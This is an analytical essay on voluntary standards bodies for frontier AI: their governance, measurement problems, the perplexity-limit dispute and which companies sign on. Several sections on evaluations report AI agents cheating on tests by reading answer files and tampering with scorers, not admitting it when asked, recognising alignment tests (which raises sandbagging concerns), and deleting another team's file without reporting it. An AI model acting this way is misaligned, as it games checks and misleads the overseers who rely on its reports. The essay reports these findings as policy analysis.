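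Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and one of the most vocal privacy advocates in the Do Not Track working group, resigned in July 2013. Mayer counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails in a letter that AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group* prints in full. The deadline for a near-final text had moved from January 2012 to April, June and October, and then to July 2013. The members still disagreed about what information websites could collect and keep, and whether websites could ignore a browser that sent the Do Not Track signal improperly.

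Mayer had the technical knowledge, having written a cookie-blocking patch for the Firefox browser, but he wrote in the letter that the time, travel and effort were no longer worth it. The figures do not prove that advertisers deliberately prolonged the talks, and the advertisers also complained about the delays. But websites could keep tracking people while the group argued, so each missed deadline hurt the advertisers less than it hurt the advocates.

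### Leaving

Two weeks before Mayer's resignation took effect, the advertisers had lost an important decision about which draft the group would work from. Their trade body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, wanted the group to use its proposal, which would have limited companies' ability to keep the specific web addresses a person had visited but still let them collect general interests such as "interested in travel", according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The co-chairs confirmed in W3C's *Explanatory memorandum* that the group would use a different draft.

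The Alliance left in September. In its withdrawal letter, Mastria (2013) complained that the group had still not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent, and accused co-chair Peter Swire of abandoning W3C's procedures to push through a preferred approach. Mastria also quoted Mayer's resignation in support. The Alliance planned to run its own process on browser signals and invite consumer groups to join.

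The remaining members finished a technical specification for the signal, but too few websites honoured it. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, as staff member Xueyuan put it, "adoption has not proceeded". Losing the vote did little harm to the advertisers because the standard could not work without their cooperation. Legislators have since taken up a similar idea. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) describes a state law that gives browser makers until 2027 to offer a signal telling websites not to sell or share the user's personal information.

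When civil society leaves, the companies can often carry on. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code for facial recognition. Nine advocates walked out in June 2015. They explained in a joint statement that industry representatives would not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission (EFF, *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process*, 2015). The advocates had asked that, at a minimum, people be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name.

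Two of them gave further reasons. Grant (2015) argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* that the talks were flawed from the start because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might restrict their business. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law noticed that the trade associations took a weaker position than some of their own members, which already turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in. An association that speaks for many companies may defend the least careful of them. A body for frontier AI could avoid this by seating the developers themselves.

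NetChoice, an e-commerce trade association, hoped the advocates would return but said it would work on a code without them, according to a news report republished by Consumer Watchdog (2015). It still expected agreement on transparency, data security and control over the sharing of facial data. Bedoya told CIO (*Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*) that without the consumer groups, this would be an "industry" process and no longer a multistakeholder one.

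Both sides can therefore threaten to leave, but the threats differ in force. If companies leave, the standard may have nobody to follow it, and with so few frontier developers, even one departure would leave a large gap. The body would lose credibility if civil society groups left, but that would worry companies only if customers, journalists or lawmakers noticed. Civil society groups would have more leverage if the body's rules prevented it from adopting a standard without them, as FSC's do.

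### MSI Integrity's verdict and a reply

The largest study of these problems is MSI Integrity's, published in 2020. It began in 2010 at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and grew to cover 40 international standard-setting bodies, only one of them specific to technology. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, including staff, members and those the standards were meant to protect. They also analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and policies and observed meetings.

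98% of the bodies that disclosed their board members had both industry and civil society representatives. Only 13% had anyone from the affected populations, such as farm workers or people living near a mine, and these people were not a majority on any board. MSI Integrity concluded that the bodies entrench corporate power. Affected people have little say, and the civil society groups that stand in for them are often short of money, divided among themselves and dependent on company votes.

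The researchers did not compare these industries with similar ones that had no such body, so the study does not show how companies would have behaved without one. Its evidence on who makes the decisions is stronger, because the researchers could read that in the bodies' own documents. MSI Integrity also used the report to announce that it would now promote businesses run by workers and communities. It blamed the bodies' failure partly on the corporate form itself, but readers can accept the figures without accepting that explanation.

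Bennett Freeman replied in a guest post on a blog run jointly by MSI Integrity and the clinic at Harvard Law School. Freeman had helped found or govern four of the bodies, including the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with government censorship and surveillance online. Freeman argued that it was too early to write the bodies off. Their founders wanted a baseline for company conduct where governments could not or would not act, and never meant to replace governments. It is also hard to count any abuses the bodies may have prevented.

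Freeman concedes that all four bodies had fallen well short of consistent results and that each had a flaw in its design or development. The Voluntary Principles were not transparent enough, and the Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing factories and farms, had no trade unions on its board. Freeman wanted the bodies to become more open and to include more companies and civil society groups from poorer countries. Freeman had spent two decades building these bodies, and the post gives little evidence that such repairs would work. Both sides want government regulation as well, and both value the bodies as places to learn and build trust. They disagree mainly about whether a body with a poor record of holding companies to account is worth repairing.

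The people affected are harder to identify in frontier AI than in clothing manufacture, where a standards body can give garment workers a seat on its board. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, anyone could be a victim, and no organisation can claim to speak for everyone. The board of an AI standards body could still include trade unions and consumer groups.

### Rules that shut out smaller developers

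Companies can also capture a standard by making it too strict for their competitors. Cohere's Aidan Gomez feared this when he accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $5 million for each model. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on one release, while a developer with $20 million would spend 25%.

Certification has had this effect in other industries. MSI Integrity warns that schemes that make producers pay for certification risk excluding the world's poorest farmers and factories. FSC's members seem to recognise the problem, since in 2025 they passed a motion to develop markets for communities and smallholders in tropical countries.

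Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be shut out even if compliance were free. A rule might require developers to monitor how people use their models, or to withdraw a model if a serious weakness is found. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do both. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old copies.

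The counter-argument is that a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. If the model's weights are public, nobody can undo the release, which is a reason to test open-weight models more carefully beforehand. A standard can also spare small companies by covering only the most capable models, as Hassabis proposed. Anyone who can afford to train such a model can probably afford to test it, although this is less clear for a developer that cheaply adapts someone else's open-weight model. Shared tests could even save small developers the cost of designing their own.

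Both arguments can be right about different rules in the same standard. Requiring a model to pass a particular test is easier to defend than requiring its developer to employ a safety team of 50, because a small company might find a cheaper way to pass the test. The body could also lend computing power or base its fees on revenue.

Giving smaller developers a seat would help them object to rules that serve only their larger rivals, but they are companies too and may want weaker rules for everyone. If one of them took a non-company seat on the hypothetical board of 15, companies would hold six seats and could block any reform without support from other members.

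## What the standard requires and whether it can be measured

A factory fire-safety standard might set process requirements, such as adopting a policy, naming someone responsible for it and holding a drill every six months. Or it might require a result, such as everyone being able to get out of the building within three minutes. An owner can meet all the process requirements even if the building has too few stairs for everyone to get out in time.

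A process standard might require a frontier AI developer to assess the risk of biological misuse before each release and record who approved the release. A result standard would set a limit, such as requiring that expert attackers with a fixed budget get past the model's safeguards in fewer than one in a hundred attempts.

Negotiations tend to produce process requirements rather than numerical thresholds. A company that already has a risk policy can accept a rule requiring one with almost no change to its practices, and so can a rival with a very different policy. A numerical threshold divides companies into those that pass and those that fail, and each can usually predict its own result. Civil society members may want a threshold but lack the data to defend a particular one. Auditors also find it easier to check that a document exists than to repeat a measurement. The chemical industry's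 Responsible Care codes likewise deal mainly with management practices.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes it as the first management-system standard for AI. A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews through which a company runs part of its business. To earn a certificate, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and likely effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certification body checks that it does so, and checks again every year.

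Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Amazon's certificate covered four named services. Applicants choose what their certificates cover, so a customer has to check the scope as well as whether the company is certified.

The certificate shows that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk and that an outsider has looked at the records. Such oversight is useful because a developer without it could lose track of a worrying test result or release a model that nobody had approved. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one certified developer might halt a release at the first sign that a model could help with a biological weapon, while another might release a similar model with a warning. The certification body does not have to test either model, and a developer can release next year's model under the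 same certificate.

Agarwal and Nene place standards like 42001 above a separate layer of test procedures for checking each requirement. Such procedures exist for some narrower properties. ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives a method for assessing how well a neural network withstands deliberate attacks. For the most serious frontier risks, developers and assessors still largely design their own tests.

### Why a safe score is hard to define

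If a consortium wanted a result, it might choose a hacking test and require extra safeguards for any model that scored above a limit.

The test might soon be useless, because a test can't distinguish between new models once they get nearly everything right. Researchers call this saturation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) points out that Anthropic described Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as saturated when Claude Opus 4.6 passed almost all of it. Anthropic had not checked those passes for cheating.

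In a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 runs individually. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions and reading answers from the test's files. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

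Scores also depend on what the tester gives the model to work with. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying a failed step. A model may finish a long task in one harness but never complete it in a simpler one. The tester also sets a budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

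An attacker can spend more than the test budget a standard sets, so even a low success rate in testing may not be reassuring. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $40, a success costs $2,000 on average. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success along with the success rate.

Limits based on training do not account for this problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a capability that takes 10^26 training calculations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts.

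Then someone has to decide which successes count. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 once reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. If a standard had required extra safeguards at 10 hours, the decision to exclude those successes would have determined whether GPT-5.4 needed them.

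Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The model may have no tendency to underperform on purpose, or it may avoid doing so when it suspects it is being tested for that behaviour.

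Of these errors, cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while a weak harness, a small budget or deliberate underperformance makes it look less capable. When a standard limits dangerous abilities, underestimating them is the worse mistake.

### What evaluators should disclose

A consortium that cannot agree on a safe score could still require evaluators to show how they got theirs. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, recommends that standards for third-party evaluations ask for six things:

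- **The claim.** Whether the evaluation compares systems, estimates the most a model can do, or tests safeguards.
- **The content.** Enough detail about the tasks to show which skills or failures they cover.
- **The system.** The model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- **The budget.** Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost.
- **The elicitation.** How the evaluator drew out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
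- **The validity checks.** How the evaluator looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, test awareness and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

An auditor could check most of the list by reading the evaluation report, which makes it much more usable than a general call for rigorous testing. But the list sets no pass mark, so an evaluator could comply by disclosing all six items about a dangerous model. It also allows omissions for security or confidentiality, and OpenAI leaves open how to test whether a model is *inclined*, rather than able, to misbehave.

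OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to include a baseline run in Codex, its own coding tool. This is sensible because testing through a bare interface can understate what customers will be able to do, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how others test its models.

In a technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes assessments of a model's dangerous capabilities from assessments of the measures meant to contain them. Outside assessors can contribute to both, so readers of a favourable report need to know which one it covers. The Forum says its members use outside assessors "where appropriate", which leaves much to each member's judgement.

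NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the EU, published its own best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July. A consortium could start from that document instead of one written by a developer.

### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This measure needs no harness and gives a model no opportunity to cheat. The proposal appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026).

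For each token in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The average score over the whole text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

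Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

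Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They proposed a result standard but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

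The measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It can also show a change of pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

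Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The largest is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

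| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o1 or o3 but scores lower than both on the index. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

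Kaplan also objects that developers can game the number by how they arrange training or format the test. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which distorts comparisons by making each token easier to predict. If two models have the same total score of 900 on a passage, one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69, inside the range that concerned Pachocki. A developer close to a limit could move away from it by switching to longer tokens. Dividing by the number of characters would prevent this, but not other ways of gaming the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict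 ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica points out that developers could also use the time to find better training methods. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still give people much more time to work on safety.

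The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki also wanted other measurements and, as Larsen and colleagues note, had already named the difficulty of comparing developers and the neglect of later training as weaknesses. Kaplan would combine several measures, according to oaoage, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but most of them bring back the problems of harnesses, budgets and test awareness. Perplexity is easier to measure partly because it is further from any particular harm. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) observe that two models with nearly the same loss may behave very differently on a given task.

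Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer three tests that could help settle the matter, although they wrote them for limits on computing power. A limit should substantially slow progress, hold up when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it applies. Perplexity does best on the third test, but only if everyone measures it the same way. Each company currently uses its own code as the test text, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. A consortium could give a neutral laboratory a secret text and have it score every developer's model per character, which would be useful even if the members never agreed on a limit.

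### A comparison from outside

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, has started publishing results before anyone has agreed on a standard. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test that uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

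Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A consortium that included all these developers would probably have struggled to publish such a ranking.

It would have struggled even more to turn the ranking into a rule. If the three companies planning the Standards Authority set the maximum cheating rate at 5%, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would pass and Gemini 4 Neon would fail. At 10%, all three would pass, and none of the companies would have to improve its model. Google could much more easily support a rule telling developers to measure cheating and take reasonable steps to reduce it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash might comply.

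The percentages also depend on the test. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July the UK AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. This is consistent with Gray Swan's low figures because the institute used different tasks. But a standard that capped cheating at 5% would mean little unless it also specified the test.

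Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data, but this makes it hard for a developer with a bad score, or a sceptical reader, to judge whether the questions were fair. An online proposal, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, suggests that AI companies could give their private tests to third parties, which would run them on a wider range of models and share the results. In the meantime, the companies could agree on common methods for running public benchmarks. Neither step would require them to agree on what score is safe.

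### The speed problem

According to ISO, a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. OpenAI's perplexity data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or about one every four months. At that rate, the company would produce nine more in the time it takes to write one standard. Other developers are releasing models too. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon came out on consecutive days in November 2026.

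ANSI announced the INCITS project on frontier AI in June 2026. If the project takes as long as a typical ISO standard, its standard will be published in mid-2029. National projects can move faster, but even an 18-month process would run to the end of 2027.

Rules about process are less likely than rules about results to become outdated during such delays, which gives negotiators another reason to choose them. A maximum score on a hacking benchmark may be out of date before the committee votes on it, while a requirement to state a test's budget will probably make as much sense in 2029 as it does now.

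A consortium could get around this by splitting the standard in two. The main text would specify what developers must test and disclose, and would rarely change. A technical committee would revise a separate list of current tests and limits every few months, much as Hassabis proposed. The committee would need people who understand the newest models, most of whom work for the developers. If the developers supplied the committee's members, they would control the list that determines whether a model passes, even if civil society had an equal vote on the main text.

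## Which companies join

Even a strict, well-measured standard doesn't bind a company that stays out. Economists use the idea of a club good to model who joins. A club good is something that members share and outsiders can't use, such as a private swimming pool. In the 2000s the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Members' main obligation is to meet the standard, and in return they get a badge that outsiders can't use.

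A company should join if

R + M + L > C

where R is what the badge adds to its reputation, M is the value of customers who insist on the badge, L is the cost of the laws that its joining helps to avert, and C is the cost of meeting the standard. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars a year, apply this to three companies. The careful one already does most of what a reasonable standard would ask, the average one does some of it, and the careless one does very little.

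| Standard | R | M | L | Total benefit | Cost to careful company | Cost to average company | Cost to careless company | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 | All three |
| Moderate | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 10 | 38 | 70 | Careful and average |
| Strict | 30 | 15 | 2 | 47 | 40 | 80 | 150 | Careful only |

All three companies join under the lax standard, but customers learn nothing from a badge that the careless company also has. The companies join only to keep lawmakers away, and they would lose that benefit too if lawmakers looked closely. Customers value the strict badge more than the moderate one, but its total benefit is only 2 million higher, because lawmakers have little reason to hold off when two of the three companies stay out. If C is all extra spending on safety, members spend 48 million under the moderate standard and 40 million under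 the strict one.

L, the benefit of lawmakers holding off, is the least dependable benefit because a company may enjoy it without joining. If the average company expected lawmakers to hold off whether or not it joined, its benefit from the moderate standard would fall to 35 million, less than its cost of 38 million, and it would do better to free ride by staying out. If every company reasoned this way, there would be no club, although fear of that outcome can persuade some companies to join.

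### Companies that join to hide

The table assumes that members meet the standard. Suppose nobody checks, and the careless company can join the moderate scheme by spending 5 million on paperwork. It gains 45 million. Once customers notice, R might fall from 20 to 5 and M from 15 to 5, which cuts the total benefit to 20 million. The average company is still paying 38 million to comply, so it has reason to leave or to pretend as well.

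In insurance, *adverse selection* means that the people most likely to make a claim are the keenest to buy a policy. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same problem with its membership. A few larger, less polluting companies joined, but on the whole dirtier companies were more likely to be members (Lenox, 2003, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*). For its first decade the programme let members monitor themselves, and it had no record of expelling anyone.

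Lenox suggests that the dirtier companies joined for legal protection. After an accident, a company that has adopted its industry's usual practices can argue that it was not wilfully negligent, even if it pollutes more than most. The companies that free-rode by staying out tended to be small or to make few chemicals, so their absence did not threaten the programme. Lenox also allows for "loners", which behave well without joining. Membership is therefore a poor guide to how a company behaves.

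Forest certification, which uses outside audits, can attract careful companies rather than careless ones. Which kind joins depends a great deal on who checks the applicants. To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, clear intentions to contribute, and a track record of safety, shown through documents, review processes and research, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

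At the time of that report, the Forum's members were still its four founders plus Amazon and Meta. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, ranked Anthropic first and Meta fourth in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which belonged to the Forum. So the worst performers do not seem to be using Forum membership to look safe. But there is no evidence that the Forum turned them away, and they may never have applied. If an entry test did keep such companies out, membership would be a better sign of safety, but the standard would not cover the developers with the most to change.

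### What has brought companies in

Few industries have a code. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written codes of environmental management, and most of those seven had been through a public disgrace.

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox notes that other chemical companies' shares fell as well. A company that had spent heavily on preventing accidents could lose money because of a competitor's accident, and could not easily prove that it was safer. Publishing its own data might even attract more criticism, because campaigners could then examine its record but not its rivals'. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code followed in 1989. The Exxon Valdez oil spill happened that March, and the oil industry had its own code by 1990.

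According to Lenox, if outsiders could tell good companies from bad ones, the good ones would have less need of a collective scheme, because they could advertise their own records and charge more. This is a problem for a consortium that hopes to publish comparable safety scores, since the leading developers might then prefer to compete on their own scores.

Public anger depends on more than the number of deaths. Nash contrasts chemicals with medicines. A 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 deaths a year in the United States to drug side effects, but drug makers had no plans for a code because they did not think they needed one. Patients feel the benefits of a medicine, whereas few people knowingly buy an industrial chemical. Frontier AI resembles both industries. Many people use and value chatbots, which may soften their view of the developers. But a few large companies dominate the industry,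 as was true of chemicals and oil, and Nash thinks such companies are more likely to write codes because so much of the industry's reputation is theirs.

AI has not had a disaster like Bhopal, which led the public to see chemical companies as one group. The reported intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face added to the urgency behind the planned Standards Authority, according to 李. It did not lead the public to see all AI developers the same way.

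Buyers can get companies to join even without a disaster. The American textile makers' association introduced an optional environmental code in 1992, and about a third of its members adopted it. Nash found that these members tended to supply companies such as The Gap, Eddie Bauer and Levi's, which had codes of their own. In the inequality, M was large for them and close to zero for the other two-thirds. The chemical distributors' code went further and required members to stop selling to customers who mishandled the products. A large bank could similarly refuse to buy AI services from an uncertified developer, but only if certified developers sold something about as good.

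The third pressure is the threat of law, which the chemical industry gave as one of its reasons for Responsible Care. A company that joins for this reason will stay interested only as long as the threat lasts. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic came to believe that the White House would never intervene, L would shrink for them.

Joining is also easier than complying. The chemical association made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989, but it set no deadline for putting all the practices into effect until 1996, when it gave members until the end of 1999. Some of the slowest companies reportedly resigned when board members and staff began pressing them. Uptake in 1990 was therefore very high, but membership was little evidence of what was happening in the plants.

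### Competing forest labels

The American forest industry had a similar reputation problem. In polls that its largest companies commissioned, about 55% of people did not believe the industry practised sustainable forestry. Then, in June 1990, the government listed the northern spotted owl as a threatened species, which ended logging on about nine million acres of the Pacific Northwest. Nash reports that the board of the industry's trade association concluded public relations alone would not be enough.

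The industry had an alternative to FSC, where it would have shared the votes with environmental and social groups. In 1994 the trade association launched its own Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and required members to adopt it. Members pledged to "promote habitat diversity", among other things. In Europe, associations of forest owners set up PEFC in 1999, and it later endorsed SFI.

When there is a rival label, a company compares its net gain from each. The average company in the table gains 45 million from the moderate standard and pays 38 million, a net gain of 7 million. Suppose an industry-backed label brings it only 20 million but costs 5 million. Its net gain is then 15 million, so it switches, even though the moderate standard brings in more than twice as much before costs. The careful company stays, because it nets 35 million from the moderate standard and could not make more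 than 20 million from the rival. If shoppers can't tell two green labels apart, more companies will choose the cheaper one.

Around 2024, FSC certificates covered roughly 160 million hectares of forest and PEFC certificates nearly 300 million, and a good deal of forest had both. The world has about four billion hectares of forest, so FSC had reached about 4% of it in three decades and PEFC about 7%. Their shares of traded timber are higher, because much of the world's forest produces little for sale.

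The larger area under PEFC does not prove that companies chose it because it was lenient. Certifying a small family forest on its own is expensive, and PEFC was designed around groups of small owners. Competition can also improve the weaker label. SFI at first relied on companies' own reports but later brought in outside auditors. Still, whenever a strict scheme tightens a rule, it risks losing companies to a cheaper competitor.

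Something similar may be happening in AI. According to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a public-private regulator, then proposed the White House accord at a state dinner and drafted it. Meta and xAI signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. A developer that finds the Standards Authority too demanding could point to the accord as proof of its commitment to safety.

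### Who has signed what in AI

One recent test of companies' willingness to join was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a government-brokered pledge agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Published lists of its signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which would explain the additions but not the omission.

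Ten companies signed, but several are far from the frontier, such as Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Of the five American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, two signed.

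| Developer | Frontier Model Forum (December 2025) | Paris Call (November 2026) | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Signed | Founder |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Founder |
| Google | Member | Not signed | Founder |
| Microsoft | Member | Signed | Undecided |
| Meta | Member | Not signed | Not expected in first round |
| Amazon | Member | Not signed | Undecided |
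| Mistral | Outside | Signed | Undecided |
| xAI | Outside | Not signed | Undecided |
| DeepSeek | Outside | Not signed | Undecided |

Google was absent from Paris, but *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon among the contributors to those principles, which appeared less than a month later. The Paris text could place a heavier burden on companies. Its signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The Dumfries principles set out human values and limits and do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Companies joined the less burdensome pledge more readily, as the inequality predicts, though Google may have had other reasons for staying away from Paris.

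The earlier pledge with the most signatories was also undemanding. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide for itself which risks would be intolerable, so a company could join without accepting anyone else's limit.

No Chinese company appears on either list of Paris signatories, and none belonged to the Forum in December 2025. But in December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Chinese rules also require a security assessment before many public chatbots can launch. Still, no organization has the leading American and Chinese developers as members and checks them all against one safety standard.

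Chinese companies will join a Western-led AI body if it benefits them. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes shared technical standards for AI agents, announced in October that it had reached 305 members in under a year. One of the newest was Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. Compatibility standards need little enforcement, because a company that ignores them makes products that don't work with anyone else's, but a developer that skips a safety test may benefit by releasing its product sooner.

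Open-weight developers are better represented in Paris than in most places, since Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face all signed the declaration. Their commitments are modest. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes every copy that someone else has downloaded. They also acknowledged the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The declaration calls it important to address that risk while preserving the benefits of open weights, but does not commit anyone to a particular step.

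### If one developer stays out

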